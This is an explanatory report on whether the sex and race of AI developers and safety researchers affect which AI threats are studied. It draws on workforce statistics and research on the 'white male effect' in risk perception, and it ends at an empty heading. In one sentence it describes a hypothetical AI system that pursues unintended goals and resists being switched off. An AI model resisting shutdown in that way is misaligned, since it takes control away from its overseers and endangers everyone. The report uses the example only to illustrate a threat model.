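# Does the demographic makeup of AI developers and safety researchers affect which AI threats get studied?

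## What is the claim, and how could it be tested?

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and those who research their dangers are mostly men and often white. Since at least 2016, critics have argued that this makeup affects which dangers receive attention. They say both groups worry about threats that could affect people like themselves and overlook threats to others.

The best-known early version of the claim is Kate Crawford's essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which the New York Times published in June 2016. Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social consequences of AI, began with warnings from Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that machines might become smarter than humans and threaten humanity's existence. Those warnings had drawn millions of dollars and led to many conferences, and Crawford called them a distraction.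 Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data, was already used to sort people into categories and choose the advertisements they see. Crawford argued that its makers were building sexism and racism into it. The examples Boing Boing picked out of the essay include criminal sentencing, policing, hiring and terrorist watchlists.

Crawford then offered a demographic explanation. The loudest voices in the debate over superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) belonged to "affluent white men", Crawford wrote, and perhaps what threatened them most was an "apex predator" made of software. For people who already faced bias, the threat was already here. The reasoning is that someone whom courts, lenders and police treat well has little to fear from a machine that copies those institutions' habits, but could still be hurt by a machine that hurts everyone.

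Crawford's "perhaps" matters, because a reader can accept that the harms were real and neglected and still doubt that the sex, race and wealth of the people talking explain the neglect. That October, Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*, which focused more on method. Crawford and Calo (2016) pointed out that hospitals and courtrooms already used autonomous systems, but there was no agreed way to assess their lasting effects on people. One example was software that predicts where crimes will happen from historical records, and so may send still more police to places that they already watch too closely. A shortage of methods could leave those effects unstudied whatever the field's makeup. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made another criticism that could be right whoever the researchers are. They called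 the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical one, meaning research that looks at the institutions around a system as well as the system itself.

The demographic version of the claim has still gained supporters. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI and the falling sky* that developers who are predominantly white, male and Western may miss things that a more diverse group would notice. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who both worked at university centres that study human extinction, made the related argument in *Democratising Risk* that their field relied on a moral outlook that few people share. Most recently, Silva and Oduro (2026) argued in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety researchers reserve the word "catastrophe" for events that would affect the white, well-off man whom Western thinkers have long treated as the standard human.

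### Two claims in one charge

The underrating claim is that developers (the people who build AI systems, mainly at companies) judge AI's dangers in general too low because of who they are. It concerns risk perception, or how large and how acceptable people judge a danger to be, which researchers measure with surveys. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that a 2025 poll by Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

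The narrowing claim holds that the field studies some threats and neglects others because of who is in it. Testing it requires measuring which threat models researchers work on. A threat model is a description of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and whom it would hurt. In one threat model, a bank trains software on its old lending decisions, and the software turns down the applicants the bank used to turn down, who go without loans and never learn why. In another, a highly capable AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, resists their attempts to switch it off, and hurts everybody. The narrowing claim is about which threat models researchers write down and investigate, not how worried they are about each one.

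Either claim can be true without the other. A group might rate every danger low and give biased lending and runaway machines the same small share of effort. Another group might rate one danger extremely high and ignore the rest. Something like both attitudes exists within AI. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay Nicholas Carlini wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, describes a spectrum of concern about AI. People at one end think that nothing bad has happened and that faster is better. Carlini finds many of them in the companies that build the models, and especially among the venture capitalists who fund those companies. People at the other end expect future systems to take control.

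The charge of underrating AI's dangers is a poor fit for some of the people critics direct it at, such as Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. In 2023 *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the harms of language models that the researcher Timnit Gebru had described. According to Silva and Oduro, he replied that machines displacing humans as the "apex intelligence" posed a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination did. Hinton clearly takes AI's dangers seriously, but critics object to how he ranks them.

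The best-known finding in the survey literature is the white male effect: white men in the United States, on average, rate many hazards as less risky than everyone else does. That would support the underrating claim, but it doesn't support Crawford's picture of affluent white men alarmed about superintelligence. If anything, it makes that picture harder to explain. The Seismic poll is similarly mixed. Women were far more concerned than men overall, but Transformer reports that every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

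### Which field, and which risks?

Whether "the field" neglects a threat depends on how the field is defined. In this report, AI safety means research on misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), misuse and loss of control of highly capable AI, including catastrophic outcomes. AI ethics means research on the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions no one is accountable for. Silva and Oduro use nearly the same definitions to sort conference papers, and they say that drawing this line is their main design decision. They chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in the policies that determine which risks oblige them to act. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a wider one that covers malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society at large. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?*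 (2025), would widen it further and judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, giving work on bias, misinformation and privacy the same standing as other work.

The choice of definition can settle the answer in advance. Under the narrow definition, "AI safety neglects racial bias" is partly true before anyone counts papers, because papers on racial bias are classified as ethics. Silva and Oduro concede this and add measures that don't depend on the classification, such as the words an abstract uses for the racial harm it describes. Under the broad definition, the same papers count as safety research, so the neglect appears smaller even though no more research has been done.

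A fair test therefore has to look at research on AI's dangers as a whole, because one group of researchers can leave a danger to another, as cardiologists leave skin disease to dermatologists, without that danger being neglected. One group could still take nearly all the resources, and Crawford's remark about millions of dollars was a complaint about that kind of disproportion. Disproportion is harder to judge than absence, since it requires some view of how much attention each danger deserves.

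Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord later defined it in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include extinction, but they also include other outcomes. Cremer and Kemp observe that Bostrom's framework treats a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress as a worst-case outcome. Most people would agree that extinction is bad, but they would agree much less about what humanity's potential consists of. If the makeup of the field has affected its definitions, it is therefore more likely to have affected the idea of "potential".

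### The causal chain

For the narrowing claim to be true, the makeup of the field has to affect what its members judge dangerous or find interesting. Those judgments and interests have to affect which topics they choose, and their choices have to add up to a difference in what the whole field covers. The underrating claim requires only that the makeup of developers affects how dangerous they judge threats to be, plus some reason to think they judge the danger to be lower than it is.

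Critics have suggested two ways that the demographic makeup of AI developers and researchers could affect their judgment of AI's dangers. The first is through personal exposure to harm. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker said that most people in the tech industry need not worry personally that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or a chance at parole. The second is through knowledge. Jecker and colleagues argue that developers who do not know the social setting in which a system will operate can harm people without foreseeing it. Researchers can acquire this knowledge by reading or by asking the people concerned, but exposure depends on their position in the world. Surveys would support a link between makeup and judgment if women and men, or Black and white researchers, ranked AI's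 dangers differently while doing the same kind of work. They would count against it if the differences appeared among the general public but not among specialists.

The idea that researchers' interests determine their topics assumes that they are free to follow those interests, and often they are not. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications before publication, and that researchers chose projects with this review in mind. Supporting evidence would be researchers taking up different topics when they have a real choice, and newcomers from different backgrounds bringing new topics.

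Causation might also run the other way, with the field's research agenda shaping its demographic makeup. Transformer suggests that women are scarce in AI safety perhaps in part because the field ranks near-term social and economic harms below more abstract problems. A snapshot in which women mostly work on discrimination and men mostly work on loss of control fits either direction equally well, so it matters a good deal whether new people arrived before or after the topics opened up.

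Critics argue least for the step from differences between individuals to differences in what the field studies. This step can fail even when individuals differ, because a few people with money or seniority may set the agenda for everyone else. The publication Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and the grantmakers around it. If Hendrycks is right, a different mix of junior researchers would have done little to stop the surge. Good evidence for this step would show that teams, conferences or periods with different makeups also cover different threats, and that the change in makeup came first. If the makeup changed but the coverage did not, the step would fail.

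Few studies trace the whole path from researchers' demographics to the threats they study. Silva and Oduro usefully stated in advance which results would contradict them. For example, they expected papers to describe racial harm as bias, and said they would be wrong if papers described it as a safety problem. But they coded abstracts without recording who wrote them. Their counts therefore measure only how papers describe harms, and even if the results matched their expectations, they would be compatible with any explanation of how the field came to look that way.

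### Rival causes

At least five other things could give AI research its present priorities, and each of them tends to accompany a particular kind of person.

- Selection: people who already hold certain views enter the field, so its members differ from others of their own sex or race.
- Training: mentors and fellowship programmes can hand their priorities to newcomers of any background.
- Money: donors tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of resources, pay for much of AI safety research and can favour the topics they care about.
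- Employer: companies can discourage work that embarrasses them, and they may gain when talk of distant calamity overshadows the harm their products do now.
- Ideas: anyone who believes that extinction outweighs every other loss will rank it above discrimination, whatever that person's sex or race.

Selection looks like a serious rival to the demographic explanation. If men in the Seismic poll put existential risk last, as every other group did, then being a man cannot be enough to make a safety researcher put it first. Something else must distinguish the men who do. They may have been convinced by an argument like one from the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro). A woman or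 a Black researcher who found this argument convincing would presumably rank the risks the same way.

One way to test the claim is to compare researchers who share training, funders, employers and beliefs but differ in sex or race. However, sex or race may also influence what people believe. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the idea that humans should explore "posthuman" ways of living; 90% of them were men. Men may simply have heard about transhumanism first, through friends and the technology business. Or something about being a man may make the idea attractive, in which case a comparison that held beliefs constant would remove part of the effect the critics describe. Ignoring beliefs, though, would attribute to demography whatever the beliefs did by themselves. Researchers would have to make the comparison both ways,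 and also find out whether people adopted the belief before or after they took the job.

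## Who builds AI, and who studies its dangers?

Critics are right that AI researchers and technical staff at AI companies are mostly men, and safety researchers probably are too. It is harder to check whether they are often white, and describing developers that way leaves out the many who come from China and India.

### AI researchers at large

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has the broadest recent figures on sex. They come from Zeki, a data company that identifies AI authors and inventors through work such as papers, datasets and new models. In 2025, women made up 27.7% of the people Zeki identified in the United States, 27.4% in Britain and 28.0% in India. Across 21 countries, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. It has stayed flat in almost every country since 2010, even though the field has grown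 rapidly.

Nobody had to answer a questionnaire to appear in Zeki's data, which removes one common source of bias. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

In other counts, women make up about a fifth to a third of the field. The National (2025) reports that Interface, a think tank, analysed nearly 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide and found that 22% were women. WomenTech Network, which compiles statistics on women in technology, puts the share at 34.3% among AI professionals on LinkedIn in the United States. Both could be right, because a person can have AI skills on a LinkedIn profile without ever publishing a paper or training a model, and counts that focus on research and engineering tend to include a smaller share of women.

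The National also reports, without giving a year, that women make up 18% of authors at leading AI conferences. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) already cited estimates of 15–20%, so the 18% may well be an old number.

Many of these statistics also depend on guesses about individuals' gender. LinkedIn described its method for an earlier analysis in *Gender Equity in the Workplace*. It used members' stated gender where available, otherwise inferred gender from their pronouns or first names, and dropped anyone it still couldn't classify. Inferring gender from first names works badly for some nationalities. Chinese names in Roman letters often give no clue to sex, because characters typical of men's names and of women's names can share a spelling. If a method drops many Chinese researchers, its estimate of the share of women could be too high or too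 low.

AI researchers seem to be young, though the evidence on age is thin. In early 2022, interviewers spoke with 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The interviewers estimated from graduation dates that the researchers' average age was about 31. More than a third were doctoral students.

### Staff at AI companies

Much of the current evidence on companies comes from LinkedIn, which counts a firm as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are AI-related, according to the journalist Josie Cox. That definition includes far more firms than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Carrier Management (2026) reported that, in an analysis of roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries, women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere. They held only 13% of executive posts at AI companies. Cox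 reports that women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at the same firms, so recruitment is unlikely to change this quickly.

The closest thing to a figure for the leading labs is a job title. AI labs often use "member of technical staff" for people who do both research and engineering. Men took 82% of new US hires with that title in 2025, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), compared with 74% of hires into AI roles generally. Data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, split about evenly between men and women. The median listed pay was $51,000 for annotators and $223,000 for members of technical staff. A company could therefore have a fairly balanced AI workforce on paper while men did most of the work that shapes its models. (The 82% describes new hires, not everyone in the job, and firms other than the leading labs use the title too.)

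LinkedIn's figures do not cover race, for which outsiders have mostly relied on companies' own diversity reports. Black employees made up 5.7% of Google's workforce and Latino employees 7.5%, according to its report for 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Its leaders were 5.1% Black, 4.3% Hispanic and 32.8% women, and Fortune described the leadership as largely Asian and white. These figures cover all of Google, including its lawyers and sales staff, so they can't show the demographic makeup of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

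Even this kind of evidence is getting scarcer. In HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), Microsoft said it would not produce a traditional diversity report that year and had moved to "stories, videos, and insights". Large American companies disclosed less in 2025, especially about women in management and in the workforce as a whole, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025). British law still requires employers with at least 250 staff to publish the pay gap between men and women. In its *Binary Gender Pay Gap Report 2025/26*, Google put its median hourly gap in the UK at 11% and attributed it to the shortage of women in senior and engineering jobs. The report gives no figures by race and no separate figures for DeepMind.

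The United States government may stop collecting the data as well. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 in July to propose ending a requirement, dating from 1966, that private employers with at least 100 staff report their workers' sex and race every year. The commission called the data unnecessary for enforcing the law and a burden on employers. At a hearing in August, the researcher Donald Tomaskovic-Devey said that without the data "our society will be flying blind", according to Savage and Olson (2026), in *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection*. The loss would be smaller for AI than that suggests, because employers sort their workers into ten broad job categories, which can't separate someone who trains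 language models from someone who maintains a payroll system.

### How white are AI's developers?

Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019 and asked about race both times. White respondents were 60% of the first sample and 61% of the second. Asian respondents were 26% and 17%, and Hispanic respondents 4% and 5%. The Black share rose from 1% to 6% in two months, but those percentages represent only one respondent out of 98 and about five out of 86. Even in a random sample, five out of 86 would be consistent with a true share of about 2% to 13%.

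The samples weren't random either. Krafft and colleagues recruited volunteers through international AI mailing lists and the lists of a few universities, mostly American. They compared their samples with a Pew report on US computer workers, who were 65% white, 19% Asian, 7% Black and 7% Hispanic, and judged the bias to be small. This is somewhat reassuring, but US computer workers are a different population from AI researchers on international lists.

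Taken at face value, the surveys show a field about as white as the United States, where about 58% of people were white and not Hispanic in the 2020 census. Asian researchers were overrepresented by the same standard, and Black and Hispanic researchers were underrepresented. White men may not have been a majority. Men were 70% of the first sample and 77% of the second, so if race and sex were unrelated, white men made up between 42% and 47% of the samples, well above their share of the American population, which is about 30%.

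The word "white" describes the people who build AI much less accurately worldwide than in the United States. Chinese institutions contributed to 17.8% of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024, compared with 11.1% for Europe, 7.6% for India and 7.3% for the United States. American institutions contributed to 46 of that year's 100 most-cited papers, and Chinese institutions to 41. These counts have serious gaps, because they cover only papers in English, which probably understates China's share, and 39% of the publications had no identifiable country.

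They also record where authors work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. Of the 97 researchers interviewed, 57 worked in the United States, but only 27 had taken their first degree there. Eleven had taken theirs in China and eleven in India, while only four worked in China. The sample is small, and a first degree is an imperfect guide to nationality and a worse one to race. Still, the pattern is consistent with ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026), which reports from the Stanford data that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country.

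Whether the charge is wrong about developers depends on which version is meant. Crawford wrote about the loudest voices in a debate, and the makeup of the workforce is little guide to who those are. Jecker and colleagues wrote about developers, and "predominantly white, male and Western" is a poor description of AI developers worldwide, although they are predominantly male.

A critic could reply that "white" is shorthand for people with little personal exposure to biased software. In that sense, a man from China's Han majority working in Beijing has as little to fear from biased Chinese software as a white man in Seattle has from American software. I think this version of the argument is better, but it makes exposure depend on a researcher's position in the country that uses the system. The same man would be more exposed if he moved to California, where immigration officials and police might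 treat him less well. Researchers could test whether whiteness matters by comparing American laboratories with Chinese ones that have hardly any white staff. If both neglect the same threats, whiteness itself can't be the explanation.

### Safety and ethics researchers

AI safety has no membership list, so people often use effective altruism as a stand-in because many safety researchers come from that movement. In the movement's 2024 survey of 2,078 people, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women and 4.9% described their gender in another way. Three quarters were white and 10.3% were Asian. The average age was 32. Nearly 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25, which is at least as relevant to Crawford's word "affluent" as to "white".

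The white share has fallen from 88.5% in 2017, while the share of men has hardly changed since 2018. Recent joiners include more women than early joiners. That could mean the movement now recruits more women, or that women leave sooner than men. These two explanations would have very different consequences for who ends up senior.

The survey's respondents may not resemble the movement as a whole. Nobody can check, because the movement's true makeup is unknown, and the survey's organisers suspect that less committed members are less likely to answer. About 40% fewer people answered the gender question in 2024 than in 2022, so small changes between the two years may only reflect differences in who replied.

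More importantly, most effective altruists aren't AI safety researchers. Many donate money or work on other causes. Those pursuing research may be more male than the group as a whole, since 20.2% of men in the survey gave research as their main career strategy, compared with 14% of women. Among respondents pursuing research on any subject, there were nearly four men for every woman. When the technology company AE Studio surveyed safety researchers directly, its sample had roughly nine men for every woman.

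Safety researchers are also concentrated geographically, with several of the best-known organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. The Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco; METR, which tests what AI models can do, is in Berkeley; and the UK AI Security Institute is in London. Researchers of any race who move to one of these places meet many of the same colleagues and funders, which makes it harder to separate the influence of demography from that of location.

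AI ethics researchers are the hardest to count because they work in law, philosophy and sociology departments as well as in computer science, and many would not call themselves AI researchers. Crawford and Gebru, two of the best known, are women, but a few famous researchers are a poor basis for estimating the share of women in the field. Conference attendance gives a rough idea of the field's size. Stanford HAI recorded about 630 people in 2025 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and about 26,400 at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference it tracks. Online participation makes these totals less precise, and some ethics researchers publish at NeurIPS. Even so, FAccT's audience is a very small part of AI research, whatever its demographic makeup.

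### How the four groups differ

Men outnumber women by nearly three to one among AI researchers in the United States, and by more than four to one among recent hires to the labs' main technical job. Safety researchers are probably at least as male as AI researchers overall, but the ratio could plausibly be anywhere between three to one and nine to one. No figure for ethics researchers is as reliable as those for AI authors, so the evidence supports at most the first half of the common view that safety researchers are mostly men and ethics researchers are mostly women.

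The racial makeup of AI safety may be closer to the critics' description than that of AI development. White men make up an estimated 42–47% of the AI researchers in Krafft and colleagues' surveys and, by the same calculation, about 52% of effective altruists. I wouldn't rely much on a gap that small, because the surveys used volunteers, were taken five years apart, and in one case covered effective altruists rather than safety researchers. A bigger difference is probably that many developers are Chinese or Indian, both in Asia and in American labs, while there is little sign of a comparable workforce in the safety organisations of Berkeley and London.

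These numbers also limit what researchers can test. There are enough women in AI to compare their views with men's, but comparing Black and white specialists is harder. Even the Pew Research Center, which has far more resources than most academic teams, could not report its AI experts' views by race.

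## Why do white men, on average, report less risk than other people?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have found in American surveys that white men, on average, report less risk than other people, a pattern called the white male effect. It might support the suspicion that AI's builders take its dangers too lightly because of who they are, but how far depends on why the effect exists. If white men worry less in general, they should underrate AI's dangers too. But AI may or may not be affected if they play down only the dangers that it suits them to dismiss.

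### The first survey

Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, researchers at Decision Research in Oregon, discovered the effect in a telephone survey, which they reported in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994). The survey covered a random sample of 1,512 English-speaking people in the United States between November 1992 and January 1993, with a response rate of about 51%. Respondents rated how much risk each of 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, pesticides, smoking, suntanning and air travel, posed to the health of the American public. The scale was 1 (almost no health risk), 2 (slight risk), 3 (moderate risk) and 4 (high risk). The researchers averaged each person's 25 answers into a hazard index.

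White men averaged 2.8 on the index, white women and nonwhite men each averaged 3.1, and nonwhite women averaged 3.3. White women gave significantly higher ratings than white men on all 25 hazards, and nonwhite men did so on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress.

A difference of 0.3 is less than a third of the step from "slight" to "moderate", so many white men were more worried than many white women. But the gap was in the same direction for 25 hazards as different as radon and street drugs, which is hard to explain by chance.

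It also looked like a problem for biological explanations. If women worried more because they bear children or are physically more vulnerable, then nonwhite women should have worried more than nonwhite men. Flynn and colleagues concluded that the cause was more likely to be social or political. Their evidence was weaker than it seemed, because they had only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, and put Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian respondents into one category. A sample that small can easily miss a moderate difference. *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk* (Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic, 2004) used a survey from 1997–98 with more than twice as many nonwhite respondents. White men again gave the lowest ratings, but nonwhite women rated 10 of 19 hazards significantly higher than nonwhite men did, though a stricter statistical test cut the 10 to 2.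 Nonwhite Americans may also have a sex gap, but a smaller one than white Americans have.

Education and income don't explain the effect either. Flynn and colleagues first predicted people's scores from their education, income, age, politics, children at home and a few attitudes, then added sex and race. Sex and race still predicted the scores nearly as strongly as they did alone.

### A small group of men, or most of them?

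White men's average risk rating could be lower because a minority of them rate hazards much lower than other people do, or because white men in general rate them slightly lower. Suppose that everyone else averages 3.1 on the hazard index. If seven out of ten white men also average 3.1 and the other three average 2.1, the ten together average (7 × 3.1 + 3 × 2.1) ÷ 10 = 2.8, which is the figure in the 1994 survey. They would also average 2.8 if each of the ten rated hazards 0.3 lower than other people did. Only in the second case would "white men see less risk" be true of most white men.

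Researchers in this field have often given the first explanation. Finucane and Slovic (1999), quoted on Andrew Gelman's blog (2005), attributed the effect to "about 30 percent of the white male sample". The figure in the original survey was higher, at 246 of 616 white men, or 40%. Satterfield and colleagues used the same method and got 48%.

This method doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Flynn and colleagues removed white men from the sample, starting with the lowest score, until the average of those who remained matched everyone else's. The averages matched because the researchers kept removing men until they reached that point. Similarly, removing the shortest women from a sample until the rest were as tall as the men on average would not show that a group of unusually short women is the reason women are shorter on average.

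In the 1994 data, being a white man had a correlation of 0.33 with the hazard index, which puts the average white man about 0.7 standard deviations below the average of everyone else (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If white men's scores formed the same bell curve as other people's but shifted lower by that amount, the procedure would remove about 44% of white men. It actually removed 40%, which is close enough that the split is no evidence for a distinct minority of white men who see unusually little risk.

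Compared with all other respondents, the low-scoring white men were more likely to have a degree (43% against 26%) and to call themselves conservative (48% against 33%). They were much more likely to trust the experts and engineers who build, run and regulate nuclear plants (63% against 40%). Half of them rejected the idea that local people should be able to close a nuclear plant they thought unsafe, compared with a quarter of the others. Such scores were not confined to white men. Of the 873 other respondents, 124 (about 14%) scored lower than the highest scorer in this group. The low-scoring white men shared an outlook as much as a demographic category, which led later researchers to sort people by outlook first and then look at their fears.

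### Asian American men

Researchers questioned early on whether the pattern was limited to white men. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (2000), Finucane and colleagues' analysis of the 1997–98 survey, confirmed that white men reported less risk but called the difference between them and other people "more complex than originally thought". Asian men, for example, resembled white men in their views of certain risks, according to a summary in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005).

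Kahan and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Palmer, who found that white men and Taiwanese American men both rated health and technology risks low. White women, Taiwanese American women, and Black and Mexican Americans of both sexes rated them higher. The white and Taiwanese American men both leaned towards individualism, and neither group stood out on financial risks. Palmer suggested dropping the word "white" and calling the pattern a "low risk" effect.

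This matters for AI because so many of its developers are Asian men. Palmer's result would support the underrating claim if it applied to them, but the evidence conflicts. Among the 101 Asian respondents in the 1997–98 survey, Satterfield and colleagues found that women gave higher average ratings than men on only 5 of 19 hazards, nearly the reverse of Palmer's pattern. A sample of 101 is small for a category as broad as "Asian", which covers people with very different histories. Both studies also sampled people living in the United States, so they are a poor guide to engineers in Beijing or Bangalore.

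### Power and vulnerability

Flynn and colleagues speculated that white men may feel safer because they run, and profit from, many of the activities that make the world risky, while other people have less say in those activities and benefit less from them. They acknowledged that their survey couldn't fully test this idea. It is close to Nancy Jecker's argument that most people in the tech industry have little to fear personally from a biased algorithm.

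Satterfield and colleagues designed their survey partly to measure vulnerability and perceptions of environmental injustice. They asked six questions about vulnerability, such as whether respondents often felt discriminated against, whether they were benefiting from economic growth, and how good their medical care was. About 18% of white men said they often felt discriminated against, compared with 21% of white women and about half of nonwhite men and women. The researchers asked four more questions about environmental injustice, such as whether hazardous facilities were more common in minority communities.

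People who felt vulnerable and saw injustice rated hazards higher. Satterfield and colleagues tested whether this explained the differences by race and sex, using regressions, which estimate how strongly each characteristic predicts the ratings when the others are held constant. On a common scale, race had a weight of 0.22 and sex 0.28 when they were the only predictors. Adding vulnerability and injustice reduced the weight for race to 0.10 and the weight for sex to 0.24. These two perceptions may therefore account for about half of the racial difference but very little of the difference between women and men.

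The questions about vulnerability and injustice partly measure the perceived risk they are supposed to explain. One of the vulnerability questions asked whether people had little control over risks to their health, and all of the injustice questions concerned pollution or hazardous facilities. Someone already worried about pollution would tend to agree with them.

More direct evidence about exposure is mixed. Satterfield and colleagues cite research by Greenberg and Schneider in neighbourhoods with several serious hazards, where men were as worried as women. In the 1997–98 survey, white men who scored high on both vulnerability and injustice also rated hazards much as other high scorers did, though there were only 34 of these men. But when respondents rated the risk from a subset of the hazards to themselves and their families, the pattern was similar to the one in their ratings of risk to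 the American public. If personal exposure were the main cause, the gap should have been wider in the personal ratings.

### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues proposed that people judge danger in ways that protect their standing. If a man is respected for running a factory, the claim that factories poison rivers also implies that he deserves less respect, so he has a motive to doubt it. The researchers first called this "cultural status anxiety", then renamed it "identity-protective cognition" in the version they published in 2007, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*. The term means the tendency to play down a risk when taking it seriously would threaten one's group or its standing.

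The theory draws on work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who sorted people's values along two dimensions. The first runs from hierarchists, who think that rank, sex or family should help to decide who does what, to egalitarians, who don't. The second runs from individualists, who expect people to look after themselves, to solidarists, who expect the community to look after its members. Kahan and colleagues measured both dimensions by asking respondents whether they agreed with 32 statements, such as that the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. They then split respondents into halves at the median score on each dimension, which gave four outlooks.

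Their 2004 telephone survey reached 1,844 American adults and deliberately included extra Black respondents. Nearly half of the white men (49%) were hierarchical individualists, compared with 31% of white women, 11% of Black women and 8% of Black men. Most of the Black men (58%) were egalitarian solidarists. Respondents also rated how serious the risks of nuclear power, global warming and pollution were. The average scores for environmental risk from the 2005 draft are below. A higher number means more concern.

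| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

White men's concern about the environment depended heavily on their outlook, while Black respondents' concern hardly did. Among hierarchical individualists, white men scored 0.60 below Black men. Among egalitarian solidarists, white men were about as concerned as everyone else, and the 0.15 gap between them and Black men was not statistically significant.

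The regressions supported the same conclusion. Race stopped predicting environmental concern once Kahan and colleagues took worldviews into account. Sex still predicted it until they separated out hierarchical white men. Neither sex nor race then made a significant difference among everyone else, so they concluded that the white male effect came entirely from hierarchical white men.

That conclusion is a little too strong. In the raw averages, white women who were egalitarian individualists still worried significantly more than white men with the same outlook, although the theory predicts no such gap. Hierarchical white men also made up about 68% of the white men in the sample, so it's not surprising that the gap disappeared without them.

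Abortion was a harder test of the theory, which predicted that a different group would be the most worried on this issue. The researchers asked whether women who have abortions endanger their health, and they expected hierarchical women to see the most danger, since abortion rights seem to devalue the motherhood that earns those women respect. Among white respondents, hierarchical women did see the most danger, and they accounted for the whole difference between the sexes. But Black respondents rated the danger higher than white respondents did, and worldviews explained none of that difference.

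It is less certain whether the scales measure a cause. The beliefs that equal rights have gone too far and that global warming isn't serious are both political opinions, so a link between them may show only that people who hold one conservative opinion tend to hold another. In the regressions for environmental risk, calling oneself conservative mattered much less once the worldview scales were included, which suggests that the scales and ordinary ideology overlap considerably. McCright and Dunlap found the same pattern using political ideology alone, according to a review that Kahan posted in 2012 for the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the worldview scales. They thought that a general wish to defend the existing order also played a part. Kahan regarded that as a rival explanation and wanted a study that tested the two against each other. None of these surveys can settle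 the question, because each recorded people's beliefs at only one moment.

### What the "fearless" men fear

If white men with hierarchical and individualist views report less risk because they are protecting their standing, they should still worry about whatever threatens that standing, including laws.

Kahan checked this first in the 2012 survey of 800 people, where white men were less worried than others about climate change but more worried that high business taxes would harm Americans' health, safety or prosperity. The hierarchical individualists among them produced both differences. The second check, which the Cultural Cognition Project published in June 2013, covered more risks and compared white men of this outlook, a little under a sixth of the population, with everyone else. These men were less worried about climate change and guns, but more worried about handgun restrictions, environmental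 and other government regulation, privately owned drones, and the decriminalization of marijuana. The two groups differed little on childhood vaccines and genetically modified food.

Some of these "risks" are policies, and a man who dislikes gun control will probably call it dangerous in an interview. His answer may reflect his politics rather than fear. Drones are a better example because owning a drone is a private activity, like owning a gun, and the same men feared drones but not guns.

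The first surveys in this field mostly asked about pollution, radiation, chemicals and bad habits, and white men appeared less fearful in general. When surveys include taxes, gun laws and drones, white men seem instead to fear different things from other people. People who fear different things might choose to study different things, so evidence that had seemed to support only the underrating claim also bears on the narrowing claim.

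Identity-protective cognition predicts that profession should affect people's judgment of AI's dangers more than sex or race does. Developers gain standing by building AI, so they should play down its dangers, and this should be as true of a Black woman on the research staff as of a white man. Safety researchers gain standing when other people take those dangers seriously, so they have a motive to play them up. These are only predictions, but if they hold, critics of AI developers could be right that self-interest distorts people's judgment of AI and wrong to attribute the distortion to sex or race.

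### Are women simply more cautious?

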